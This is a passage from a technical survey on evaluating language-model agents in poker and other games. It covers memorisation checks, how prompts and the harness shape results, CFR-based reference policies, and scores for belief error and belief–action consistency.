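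Games against a very weak opponent reveal little about how well an agent makes decisions. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four. Each model won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random but lost all ten against Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses moves by simulating many games to the end.

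Other language models are the most realistic opponents, because they adapt and make the same sort of mistakes as deployed agents. But nobody knows their strategies, so nobody can compute an exact posterior, and a company may withdraw a model before anyone can repeat the test. Wang and colleagues seat six language models at one poker table with five programs, whose styles range from cautious and passive to reckless. No player is told who the others are. The programs never change, so the researchers can check an agent's opinion of them against their known strategies.

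### Checking for memorised strategy

Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe and chess openings all appear in textbooks and on websites, and so probably in training data. A model might play them well by recalling published advice, so good play would be weak evidence of how it handles a new situation. Researchers usually test for recall by disguising the game and checking whether the model plays worse.

Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe in four ways. The mildest replaced X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. In another version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. This is the same game, because the nine numbers fit into a 3 × 3 grid where every row, column and diagonal sums to 15. A harder version added 5 to each number, making the winning total 30. The last presented the number game as a story about jumping across a river.

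Six small and mid-sized models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. Four of the six chose optimal moves at least as often in the version with a total of 30 as in ordinary tic-tac-toe, so most of the models did not depend on the familiar board. The share of optimal moves fell from 88% to 79% for GPT-5 nano and from 90% to 78% for GPT-OSS 120B.

They may still have depended on memory, because a model can recognise the disguised game. Summaries of GPT-5 nano's reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe in 83% of cases in the mildest version and 42% in the version with a total of 30. The best evidence against pure recall comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named the game in only 26% of cases in that harder version but chose an optimal move 99% of the time. This is not conclusive, because a model can recognise a game without mentioning it.

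Changing the rules is a stronger test than changing the names, because it changes the right answer. Suppose a pot holds P chips and a player can bet b. An opponent with a middling hand who calls risks b to win P + b. If the bettor always bets the best hand and bets the worst with probability x, the caller breaks even when x(P + b) = b, so

x = b / (P + b)

In ordinary Kuhn poker, the antes make a pot of 2 and the bet is 1. In the published solution, the second player bluffs with a jack one time in three. If each player antes two chips instead, the pot is 4 and the correct rate falls to one in five. An agent that had only memorised the published solution would still bluff one time in three.

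*GENSTRAT* (2026) generates new games, which no model can have seen. Because the rules of a new game are untested, its rulebook may mislead an agent and make it look like a poor strategist. Software therefore checks 19 kinds of consistency between each rulebook and its game engine, and a model from another family rebuilds the game from the rulebook alone. Across 50 games, the rebuilt versions revealed 82 possible discrepancies, which people settled by replaying the games. The checks exposed an engine bug in two games and some unclear wording. When the researchers reran the most affected games, no model moved by more than one rank.

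Disguising a known game can also make it harder to follow. *GENSTRAT* avoids this by creating new games, but anyone who renames the pieces of a known game should check that the agent can still keep track of them. An agent that has lost track of the board will choose bad moves however well it reasons. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, in which models work out the state of a disguised game over five moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 85% of the time in checkers but 10% of the time in chess.

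### What the TriEx record contains

For each decision, Wang and colleagues save a record with six parts:

τ = ⟨o, A, a, r, P, φ⟩

Here o is the agent's observation, A is the set of legal actions, a is the action it took, r is its own explanation, P is its set of opponent profiles, and φ is a set of reference features that software computes from the game. The explanation has a sentence or two of free text and a form whose fixed options make it possible to compare thousands of explanations automatically.

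The row below is an invented example in their format. The agent is in the big blind, only the small blind is still in the hand, and all five shared cards have been dealt.

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | Own cards Q♠ J♠; shared cards K♣ Q♥ 8♦ 7♠ 2♣; river; pot 150 after a bet of 50; 50 to call; opponent called on the flop and turn |
| Legal actions | fold; call 50; raise to between 100 and 2,950 |
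| Action | call 50 |
| Explanation, free text | "Second pair is good enough here, and this player bluffs a lot." |
| Explanation, fixed options | hand strength: medium; risk attitude: neutral; main goal: take a small edge; opponent's risk: high; intended action: call; intended risk: low |
| Opponent profile, each trait from 0 to 1 | risk tolerance 0.25; aggressiveness 0.20; bluff frequency 0.15; tendency to call 0.70; tendency to reach showdown 0.65; "Calls often and rarely bets without a hand" |
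| Reference features | pot odds 0.25; equity 0.80; remaining stack ÷ pot 19.7 |

A reader can see from this row that the intended action matches the real one and that "medium" is a fair description of second pair. But the explanation assumes the opponent bluffs a lot, which conflicts with the bluff frequency of 0.15 in the agent's own profile of that opponent.

The row also shows a weakness in the reference features. Wang and colleagues estimate equity by dealing the opponent random cards 1,000 times. Of the 990 hands the opponent could hold here, the agent beats 786, ties with 6 and loses to 198, which gives an equity of 80%. That figure overstates the case for calling, because the opponent has just bet and rarely bluffs. If it would bet with all 198 better hands and only 22 worse ones, the agent wins 10% of the time and the call loses 30 chips on average. An evaluator who logs equity should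 therefore also log which opponent hands the calculation included.

Wang and colleagues say they include the equity estimate in the agent's input, but the prompt they print includes pot odds and no equity figure, so it is unclear exactly what the agents saw. This matters because an agent that has read "0.80" can write "strong hand" without judging the cards, and its explanation will then agree with the reference.

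The TriEx record has no field for the probability that the opponent holds a particular card, and an entry such as "medium" cannot be compared with a posterior. Kingston and colleagues log the agent's probabilities for each hidden state next to the correct ones, along with the full prompt, the legal actions, the chosen action, the number of retries, the reference strategy and the reward. Their record is better for measuring errors of belief, and the TriEx record is better for studying how an agent describes its opponents and its reasons, but an evaluator can save both.

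### When to ask for reasons and beliefs

A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, and any earlier text can influence what it writes next, so the order of the answers affects what we can infer from them.

| How the agent answers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reasons or beliefs first, then the action, in one call | writing the answer can change the action |
| Action first, then reasons or beliefs, in one call | the agent can fit its answer to the action |
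| Beliefs in one call, then an action in a second call that includes them | the beliefs can change the action, and may get more weight than they would have had |
| Action and beliefs in separate calls, neither of which includes the other | differences between the two prompts can look like inconsistency |

Wang and colleagues have the agent write its explanation before its action, in a single model query. They want the explanation to reflect the agent's thinking before it acts, and this order at least prevents the agent from justifying an action it has already written. But the order does not prove that the explanation caused the action. The model may already favour calling the bet and write reasons to support that choice.

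Kingston and colleagues ask for the agent's action first and its beliefs in a separate call. The second call shows the same situation without revealing what the agent did, so neither answer can influence the other. However, the two prompts differ in other ways. Only the belief prompt tells the agent to assume an unexploitable opponent and explains in three steps how to update the probabilities. In Kuhn poker, the belief prompt has 422 words and the action prompt has 232. If the action does not fit the stated belief, the agent may have ignored its belief, or it may have imagined a different opponent when it acted. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

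For most purposes, separate calls with matching prompts seem the best choice. They cost about twice as much, but they leave the play undisturbed.

Extra instructions can substantially change a model's decisions. Zhu and colleagues tested several kinds on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, in auctions and in a procedure that matches students to schools. Laying out the possible outcomes roughly halved the models' errors, but prompts to think about what other participants would do or believe made their decisions worse overall.

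This result may not hold in poker, where an agent has to think about its opponent and a question about the opponent's cards might well improve its play. In the auctions and the matching procedure, thinking about the other participants is a distraction because the best action does not depend on them. Zhu and colleagues also asked for a short written plan in every condition, so they did not measure the effect of asking for one. They deliberately chose models that still made errors, and stronger models left little room for improvement. The experiment does show that asking an agent about its beliefs can change its decisions.

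*Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) discusses a related problem in economics experiments that pay participants for predicting accurately as well as for playing well. Participants might choose predictable actions to make the predictions easier. A language model in an ordinary test receives no such payment, but the problem could arise if training rewarded an agent for both its winnings and the accuracy of its beliefs.

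The order of the questions may matter less. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 gave similar answers whether the researchers first asked who would win a game or how likely a draw was, but this result covers only one model and one pair of questions. Researchers can easily check whether asking the questions changes an agent's play by presenting the same decisions with and without them and comparing how often the agent folds, calls and raises.

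### The harness

#### Illegal moves and the list of options

In Game Arena's chess games, the model does not get a list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal one, the harness returns only a message that the move is invalid, and after four failed attempts the model loses the game. In poker, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check, or a fold if there is a bet to call. In Werewolf, a model whose replies cannot be read forfeits its turn.

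These rules differ greatly in how much they penalize the same weakness. If a model had a 0.5% chance of failing all four attempts on each chess move, it would lose about 18% of 40-move games for that reason alone, since 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18. The evaluator may want to count these losses, because knowing the legal moves is part of playing chess, but the result should not then be read as a measure of planning.

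In TriEx, software silently replaces illegal actions with legal ones. A check when there is a bet to call becomes a fold, a raise of the wrong size becomes the nearest legal size, and a raise when raising is not allowed becomes a call. This keeps the games running, but an evaluator who sees only the final action will mistake a formatting error for a decision to fold. The log should therefore include the model's original reply as well as the final action.

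Listing the legal actions avoids most of these failures, but the order of the list can also affect the decision. When Kingston and colleagues reversed the order and compared the same decisions, 21% changed for Qwen2.5-14B, 27% for OLMo-2-13B and 19% for Mistral-Nemo. The effect varied by game, with Mistral-Nemo changing none of its decisions in Leduc poker but 93% in Liar's Dice.

The names of the actions can also affect which one a model chooses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that a model favoured the action labelled A even when the researchers switched the order, so the bias was towards the letter rather than the first position in the list. The same changes hardly affected the model's beliefs about its opponent.

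*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) balances its prompts so that a preference for the letter A, or for the first option, cancels out in the average. The game is matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Across the prompt variants, each letter stands for each action equally often and appears in each position equally often. In a related task where the prompt specifies the probability of choosing each action, the order of the options mattered most when that probability was one half.

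#### Memory and temperature

To adapt to an opponent, an agent needs to remember how that opponent has played. Game Arena gives agents a history of earlier hands with all cards revealed. This speeds up learning, but it makes the task easier than real poker, where players must guess what a folded hand was.

TriEx summarizes past play in the five traits of the opponent profile. The agent revises its estimates after each hand, but the software limits the change in each trait to 0.05, so a trait that starts at 0.5 needs at least eight of a match's 30 hands to reach 0.9. Any gradual change in these profiles is therefore partly due to this limit rather than the model.

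More memory also means a longer prompt, which can change a model's behaviour by itself. Kingston and colleagues gave their agents either a summary line or a summary with a transcript of recent hands. They point out that they did not run the necessary control, in which agents would receive a text of the same length with no useful history.

Temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model gives its most likely reply, so it cannot bluff one time in three with the same cards and prompt. Kingston and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.2 changed some of their main results, so a finding at one temperature needs to be checked at another.

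#### Instructions about how to play

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that Game Arena instructs models to play GTO because a model might otherwise choose another aim, such as protecting its chips, and its results would then understate its ability. This is a good reason when ranking models, but in a study of how a model behaves when it isn't given an aim, the instruction removes some of the behaviour under study.

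The prompt also requires models to reason with concepts such as pot odds and fold equity, the value a bet gains from the chance that the opponent folds. This makes the reasoning easier for experts to analyse. But because the prompt requires these concepts, a model's mention of "fold equity" is poor evidence that the concept affected its decision.

Even small revisions to a prompt can reverse a finding about which model responds to the state of the game, so results from a single version can mislead. Kingston and colleagues measured how often an agent's action stayed the same when the state changed. In Kuhn poker with their current prompts, OLMo ignored the state at every decision, while Mistral did so at no more than 37% of decisions, depending on the opponent. With an earlier version of the prompts, Mistral always ignored the state and OLMo mostly responded to it.

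Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, found the same sensitivity in the video games Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush. Even with carefully written prompts, changing the prompt could move scores by more than one standard deviation. Many models' scores differ by less than that. With the full harness, six of the 13 models averaged between 13.7 and 16.3 in Tetris, so another prompt might have ranked them differently. Optimising the prompts automatically made scores higher and steadier.

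#### Added structure

Zhang and colleagues also switched parts of the harness on and off. One part converts the screen into a written description of where everything is, and another stores recent moves and prompts the model to reflect on them. With both parts on, the model scored further above random play in 23 of 30 comparisons. In 2048, GPT-4o averaged 70 without help, below the 100 averaged by random play. The memory alone raised its score to 107, so the low score had come largely from repeating moves that did nothing rather than from a complete inability to plan.

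The order of the models also changed. In Candy Crush, Gemini 2.5 Pro led without the harness, scoring 177 points to o3's 106. With the harness, o3 led with 647 points and Gemini scored 416. The scores come from three runs per model, except for o3, which had only one, so the exact order is uncertain.

PokerSkill uses software to interpret each poker situation before the model sees it. Li and colleagues designed it this way because they noticed that models which explain poker theory fluently often fail to apply it, and sometimes misread their own cards. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its hand as king-queen with no pair. The software classifies the hand, the shared cards and the sequence of bets, then selects relevant advice from a library by expert players, which covers about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hand. It also removes actions that the experts consider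 unreasonable, and the model chooses from those that remain.

| Model | Loss with the standard prompt (bb/100) | Loss with PokerSkill (bb/100) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | 8.0 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 49% |

The models always played against GTO Wizard AI and were not retrained. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 with PokerSkill is the least certain, with a margin of ±6.4.

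Li and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge and needed help to apply it. That is plausible, but PokerSkill also supplies knowledge. Its tables, written by experts who had studied solver results, state how often to raise, call or fold each starting hand. PokerSkill adds the tables, labels, advice and limits on actions all at once, so the overall improvement doesn't show which of them the models needed. To find out, an evaluator could start with a plain harness and add one part at a time. If adding a correct description of the hand removes most of the losses, the model was misreading its cards.

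Asking for a decision in another form can change the result. Zhu and colleagues compared a sealed second-price auction with one in which the price rises and the model only has to say whether it will stay in. Both auctions use the same rule to set the winner and the price. In the sealed auction, Gemma bid $5.30 too little on average for items worth up to $49. With the rising price, its average error was $0.30. A claim that Gemma underbids is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the researchers asked for the decision.

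### What to log and publish

Anyone who wants to repeat or reanalyse a test will need:

- the exact version of each model, with its temperature and other settings
- every prompt word for word, including the questions about reasons and beliefs, and whether they came before or after the action and in which call
- the full state of the game at each decision, including the hidden cards, the random seed, and the legal actions in the order shown
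- the model's original reply, each retry, and any change the software made to the action
- the agent's memory at that moment, and the rule for updating it
- the opponents' strategies, or their exact versions if they are language models
- each reference value, with the assumptions and code behind it
- results from at least one other prompt, one other order of the options, and a run without the extra questions

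## Scoring each decision against a computed reference

To grade a logged decision, an evaluator needs something to compare it with. In chess or backgammon, a strong program can usually find the best move. Poker often has no single best move, and two players with very different styles can both be playing well, because the value of a bluff or a call depends on how often the opponent calls or bluffs.

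### Grading decisions instead of results

Poker researchers at the University of Alberta worked on this problem in the 2000s. Their first tool compared each action with what the player would have done if everyone's cards had been face up. This penalised sensible play, because a player with the second-best possible hand on the river was supposed to fold if the opponent held the best one and raise otherwise, even though the player couldn't tell the two cases apart.

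Billings and Kan describe its replacement, DIVAT, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*. The D is for Darse Billings, and the rest stands for Ignorant Value Assessment Tool, "ignorant" because the method ignores most of the history behind each situation. DIVAT compares the betting in each round with a baseline in which both players bet their strong hands, fold their weak ones, and never bluff or set traps. On the river, for example, if the pot is 8 and the opponent bets 2, the baseline folds the weakest 2/(8 + 2) = 20% of hands. When the real betting differs from the baseline, DIVAT values the difference using both players' actual cards.

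Their worked example is a hand of limit Hold'em in which Alfred holds the ace and king of clubs and Betty holds the seven and six of hearts. Amounts are in small bets, where one small bet is the size of a bet in the first two rounds.

| Round | New shared cards | Alfred's share of possible outcomes | Difference from the baseline | Score for Alfred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | none | 60% | each player put in one extra small bet | +0.21 |
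| Flop | K♠ 5♥ 3♦ | 76% | each player put in one extra small bet | +0.53 |
| Turn | 10♣ | 91% | Betty called instead of folding | +0.73 |
| River | 4♥ | 0% | none | 0 |

On the turn, Betty paid 2 small bets to win a pot of 12, but only four of the 44 possible river cards would give her a hand that beat Alfred's pair of kings. Her call was worth (4/44) × 14 − 2 = −0.73. One of those four cards came, and Alfred lost 11 small bets. His decisions still scored 1.46 small bets better than Betty's. A more careful version of DIVAT, which simulates the betting in later rounds, gives a difference of 1.19.

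Scoring decisions this way removes much of the luck. When a poker program played 400,000 hands against itself, DIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 4.69 to 1.86 small bets per hand, so a match needs about a sixth as many hands for the same precision. In a match of 7,030 hands against another program, the expert Gautam Rao won 0.048 small bets per hand, but his advantage measured by DIVAT was 0.011, so most of his winnings were probably luck.

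Changing the baseline's thresholds made little difference to these totals. Billings and Kan compare the baseline to a crooked measuring stick, which can still show which of two objects is longer. Over a match, the baseline's errors affect both players and largely cancel out.

They don't cancel out in a single decision. Betty's call scores −0.73 because DIVAT uses Alfred's cards, which she could not see. If Alfred had been bluffing with a hand so weak that pairing her six or seven would also have won, ten cards would have helped her and the call would have been worth +1.18. To grade the call on what Betty knew, an evaluator needs the probability of each hand Alfred might hold, which depends on how he plays. The evaluator can calculate these probabilities by assuming he plays an equilibrium strategy.

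### How a solver computes the reference policy

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which CFR+ and Deep CFR build on. CFR uses a simpler method called regret matching, which *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains with rock-paper-scissors.

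Suppose a player chooses rock and loses a dollar to paper. Paper would have tied, for a result $1 better, and scissors would have won, for a result $2 better. The regrets are therefore 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, so paper has a probability of 1/3 and scissors 2/3. If the player then chooses scissors and loses to rock, the new regrets are 1, 2 and 0. The totals over both rounds are 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

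An opponent who knew this rule could predict the player's bias and exploit it. But when both players follow the rule in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

A solver chooses an action with high regret more often, because high regret means the action would have done better than what the player did. When an evaluator grades a decision, regret is instead the value that the chosen action lost, so high regret means a bad decision.

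A hand of poker involves a series of decisions, and CFR keeps separate regret totals for every situation that a player can tell apart. It repeats the following steps many times:

1. In each situation, set the probability of each action in proportion to its positive regret total. If no total is positive, give every action the same probability.
2. Work backwards from the end of the game to find the value of each action under both players' current strategies.
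3. Subtract the average value of the current strategy from the value of each action. Multiply the difference by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to this situation.
4. Add the result to the action's regret total.

In symbols, the regret total of action a in situation I after T passes is

R(I, a) = Σₜ πₜ(I) × [vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I)]

where vₜ(I, a) is the value of the action on pass t, vₜ(I) is the average value of the current strategy, and πₜ(I) is the probability from step 3. That probability leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had deliberately steered towards the situation. This is the "counterfactual" part, and it means the solver keeps learning about situations that the player currently avoids.

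The first few passes for Kuhn poker show how this works. Suppose the first player holds the jack and both players start by choosing every action half the time. Betting wins 1 chip when the opponent folds and loses 2 when the opponent calls, for an average of −0.5. Checking averages −1.25, because the player sometimes calls a later bet with a card that cannot win. The average of the two is −0.875, so betting gains a regret of +0.375 and checking gets −0.375. (The probability of being in this situation is the same on each pass, so we can leave it out.)

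On the second pass, the first player therefore always bets with the jack. But the opponent has also updated, and now always calls with the queen or king. Betting loses 2 chips, while checking and then folding would lose only 1, so the regret for checking rises by 1. The totals are now 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for checking, and on the third pass the player bluffs 37.5% of the time. Averaging over many passes smooths out these swings, so the reference policy is the average strategy over all the passes rather than the strategy on the last one, which may still be erratic.

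CFR+ makes two main changes, which Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, found usually made the calculation at least ten times faster. It resets negative totals to zero after each pass, so an action that did badly early on can recover sooner. In the example, checking would start the second pass at 0 instead of −0.375, and the bluffing rate on the third pass would fall to 0.375/1.375, or 27%. CFR+ also gives later passes more weight in the average. (Tammelin's version updates the players in turn, so its exact numbers would differ.)

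We can know that this works without checking the whole strategy at once. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) states the theorem that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets in the separate situations, so reducing the regret in each situation lowers the bound on the total. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) explains that if each player's average regret is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy.

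The finished policy specifies the probability of each action in every situation. An evaluator can use these probabilities to compute the posterior for the opponent's hidden card and the expected value of each legal action.

### Four scores for one decision

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and the first player bets. At equilibrium, the first player has a 25% chance of holding the jack and a 75% chance of holding the king, as in the earlier example. Calling costs 1 chip to win 3, so its expected value is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0 chips, the same as folding.

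An evaluator can score this decision in several ways. Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions p and q are:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance (TVD) between two distributions is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Belief error is TVD(b, μ), where b is the agent's stated belief and μ is the equilibrium posterior. Belief–action consistency is whether the agent's action is a best response to its stated belief or, over many decisions, how often it is. The evaluator can also compute the action's regret.

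Kingston and colleagues chose total variation distance over Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, because Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the other. Language models' stated beliefs often give such outcomes zero probability.

Suppose the agent reports that the jack and king are equally likely, then folds. Its belief error is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. Folding also contradicts this belief, under which calling would be worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 chip. But the agent's regret is zero because calling and folding are equally good against an equilibrium opponent.

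The scores change if the opponent always bets, because 50% is then the correct belief and folding gives up 1 chip.

| Stated chance of a jack | Action | Belief error from the equilibrium posterior | Consistent with stated belief | Regret against an equilibrium opponent | Regret against an opponent who always bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | fold | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 chip |
| 50% | fold | 0.25 | no | 0 | 1 chip |
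| 50% | call | 0.25 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | call | 0.25 | no | 0 | 0 |

Against the opponent who always bets, the agent in the third row makes no mistake but has a belief error of 0.25, while the agent in the first row has perfect belief and consistency scores but loses a chip on average. The agent in the last row takes the right action despite a badly wrong belief, and neither regret score reflects that error.

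Regrets are also useful for training. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a CFR solver's regrets to reward a language model for each action, because the chips won at the end of a hand are a sparse and noisy signal.

### Mistakes of value and mistakes of frequency

An agent that folds the queen to every bet has zero regret on each decision, but always folding is still a mistake, because at equilibrium it should call one time in three. If it always folds, an opponent who notices can bluff with every jack. Each bluff wins 1 chip against the queen and loses 2 against the king, an average loss of 0.5, while checking the jack loses 1. The opponent, who acts first, goes from losing an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to winning 1/9.

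In Provost and colleagues' terms, this is a mistake of frequency, while folding the king would be a mistake of value. Regret against the reference policy detects mistakes of value in a single decision. To find a mistake of frequency, an evaluator has to see many decisions in the same situation or know the agent's probabilities there.

The most complete test is to compute the best response to the agent's entire strategy and measure how much that response wins. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, note that this conventionally requires going through the full game tree. Doing so is easy in Kuhn poker but not in no-limit Hold'em, and the evaluator would also need to know what the language model would do in situations it never reached.

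Provost and colleagues instead examined the models' ranges (the sets of hands with which they take each action). They charted how each model played every type of starting hand from the small blind, where the model acts first, and compared the charts with GTO Wizard AI's. GPT-5.3 raised and folded at the wrong frequencies. The language models also mixed their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI, so an opponent could infer more about their cards from their bets. Provost and colleagues suggest that the models look for the best action for the hand they hold, without considering the other hands they might have held.

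The charts alone cannot show how many of these differences lose value. If equilibrium play raises a hand 60% of the time, always raising it is a mistake of frequency, whereas folding a hand that equilibrium play always raises loses value. Telling these mistakes apart requires the expected value of each action as well as its frequency.

Some mistakes begin when an agent misreads its cards. GPT-5.3 did this in about 2% of its hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two cards of different suits. This mostly happened before the flop, and the model carried the error through the rest of the hand. Its later decisions might have been reasonable for the cards as it had read them, so an evaluator should check the agent's description of its cards before attributing a mistake to its strategy.

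Distance from the reference policy can make harmless choices look serious, which is the opposite of the problem with regret. An agent that always folds the queen is 1/3 away from a policy that folds two times in three, but it loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent. Kingston and colleagues therefore also counted how often their models chose an action whose value was within 0.01 of the best action's. The models did so in 80% of decisions in Kuhn poker and 87% in Leduc poker, but only 51% in Goofspiel, 56% in Liar's Dice and 65% in Dark Hex.

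### More than a million decisions by three models

Kingston and colleagues applied these measures to three openly available models: Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. In the main test, the models had no memory of earlier hands and played at temperature 0. Each model played 10,000 hands against each of four opponents in each of five games. This produced 1,191,747 model decisions across 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, which the researchers call cells.

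The researchers defined eight properties of good decision-making, five of which depend on the CFR+ reference.

| Property | What the researchers measure | Uses the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | whether actions change when the options get new names | no |
| Adaptivity | improvement over the course of a match | no |
| Randomisation | regret, compared with that of a player who acts at random | yes |
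| Payoff sensitivity | whether actions change when all payoffs are rescaled | no |
| Calibration | error in stated probabilities, compared with giving every possibility the same probability | yes |
| Sequential rationality | distance from the reference in situations that equilibrium play almost never reaches | yes |
| Belief quality | belief error and belief–action consistency | yes |
| Value of information | how much of the benefit of finding out something hidden the agent obtains (Dark Hex only) | yes |

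The random player was surprisingly hard to beat on regret. Qwen had lower regret than the random player in 16 of its 20 cells and Mistral in 12, but OLMo had lower regret in only nine and higher regret in seven. In the rest, the result was unclear or the model repeated one policy. The score's name, "randomisation", is a little misleading because the score measures lost value, and a model at temperature 0 can hardly randomise.

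The researchers tested sequential rationality by scripting unusual opening moves and letting the model play on. Across nine combinations of model and game, the model was clearly closer to the reference than a random player in three, clearly farther from it in three, and neither in the other three. The value-of-information score can mislead if it is read without the game log. Qwen scored a perfect 1.00 in Dark Hex by repeating one action that happened to be right.

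#### How accurate the beliefs were

The main results concern beliefs and whether actions follow from them. The belief errors below give each cell equal weight.

| | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief error | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Belief error if all possibilities get equal probability | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| Belief error after the player's first decision in a hand | 0.420 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
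| The same, if the player repeats the correct posterior from its first decision | 0.491 | 0.419 | 0.417 |
| Share of action probability consistent with the stated belief | 0.528 | 0.390 | 0.431 |
| Share expected by chance | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.375 |
| Consistency above chance where actions respond to the state | +0.19 | −0.04 | +0.17 |

A belief error of 0.25 means that, on average, a quarter of the probability is in the wrong place. The models did only slightly better than an agent that gives all possibilities equal probability. The differences between the models are smaller than the differences between cells, so these scores do not show which model has the most accurate beliefs.

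Kingston and colleagues report that an agent that never updated its beliefs would have an error of 0.167 to 0.180, lower than that of any of the three models. This comparison unfairly favors the simple agent, which starts with the correct posterior at its first decision in each hand and then repeats it, so it makes no errors until its second decision. In Kuhn poker, the second player's first decision comes after the opponent has checked or bet, so this posterior already includes a correct update.

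A fairer comparison uses only later decisions, where the models' errors rise to about 0.42. On these decisions, OLMo and Mistral are no closer to the posterior than an agent that ignores everything since its first decision, while Qwen is somewhat closer. The overall errors are lower partly because they include the start of each hand, when the models often only had to repeat the odds of the deal.

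The models could have avoided some errors without any theory about the opponent. Leduc poker has two cards of each rank, so if a player holds one and the other is face up, the opponent cannot have that rank. The prompt instructed the models to give that rank a probability of zero, but they often gave it more. In 5% to 10% of their Leduc answers, the models' beliefs and the posterior disagreed about what was possible, and this error accounts for nearly all of those cases.

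#### Whether actions followed from beliefs

A raw consistency score is hard to interpret because an agent can agree with its own belief by accident. If two actions are legal and only one is a best response, random play is consistent half the time. Kingston and colleagues therefore compute a chance level for each decision:

chance level = number of best responses ÷ number of legal actions

The chance level averages about 50% in Kuhn poker but only 12% in Liar's Dice, where players choose from up to 12 actions. OLMo's 52% consistency in Kuhn poker is therefore barely above chance, while Qwen's 44% in Liar's Dice is more than three times the chance level.

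In cells where the models mostly responded to the state of the game, Qwen was 19 percentage points above chance, Mistral was 17 points above, and OLMo was 4 points below. Even Qwen was far from fully consistent. Qwen's figure comes from 12 cells, but the other two from only four each. These margins are based on the actions the models chose, while the shares in the table are based on the probability the models gave to each action.

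Across all the games, the models' actions fit their stated beliefs about as well as they fit the true posterior. Qwen's actions were 18 points above chance when scored against its stated beliefs and 19 points above when scored against the posterior. If the models had acted on better beliefs than they reported, their actions should have fit the posterior more closely than they fit the stated beliefs.

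The scoring rule also requires more precision than the solver provides. It treats two actions as tied only if their values differ by no more than a millionth of a unit, but the solver's strategy in Kuhn poker can be off by about 0.0001 chips. An agent that correctly says 25% and folds the queen could therefore count as inconsistent because of a rounding error in the reference. This problem does not explain the low consistency, however. When Kingston and colleagues repeated the calculation with a tolerance of 0.01, the margins over all the admitted cells changed from 18 to 15 points for Qwen and from 7 to 10 for Mistral, and stayed at −1 for OLMo.

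#### Actions that never changed

The researchers also checked whether each model's actions depended on the game at all. They grouped decisions with the same seat and legal actions, then looked for groups in which the model always chose the same action even though the prompts differed. In Kuhn poker, for example, a model that always bets when acting first, whether it holds the jack, queen or king, is ignoring its card.

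This check was possible in 46 of the 60 cells. In eight of those, the reference policy's most likely action never changed, so a constant action was not a fault. In the remaining 38 cells, the model's action never varied with the state in 10, sometimes varied in 20, and always varied in eight. The constant cells were mostly in two combinations of model and game. Eight of the 10 came from OLMo in Kuhn poker and Mistral in Leduc poker, each against all four opponents.

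#### When the researchers withheld a score

If an agent always gives the same answer, its score for belief or consistency is weak evidence of how it makes decisions. Kingston and colleagues therefore set a fixed rule for withholding belief scores. They withheld a score if there were fewer than 30 usable decisions, if the software could not match the stated belief to the posterior, or if there were no different prompts to compare. They also withheld it if the model gave the same action and the same belief for every prompt in a group, even though the posterior changed between prompts.

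Under the rule, the researchers kept every belief score in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, but rejected 19 of the 24 cells in Goofspiel and Dark Hex. In 12 of the rejected cells, the model never saw a second situation from the same seat. Two others had too few different games. In the remaining five, the model saw different situations but did not respond to them, so these rejections reflect the model's behavior rather than missing data. Each cell had three belief scores, so the researchers kept 123 of 180.

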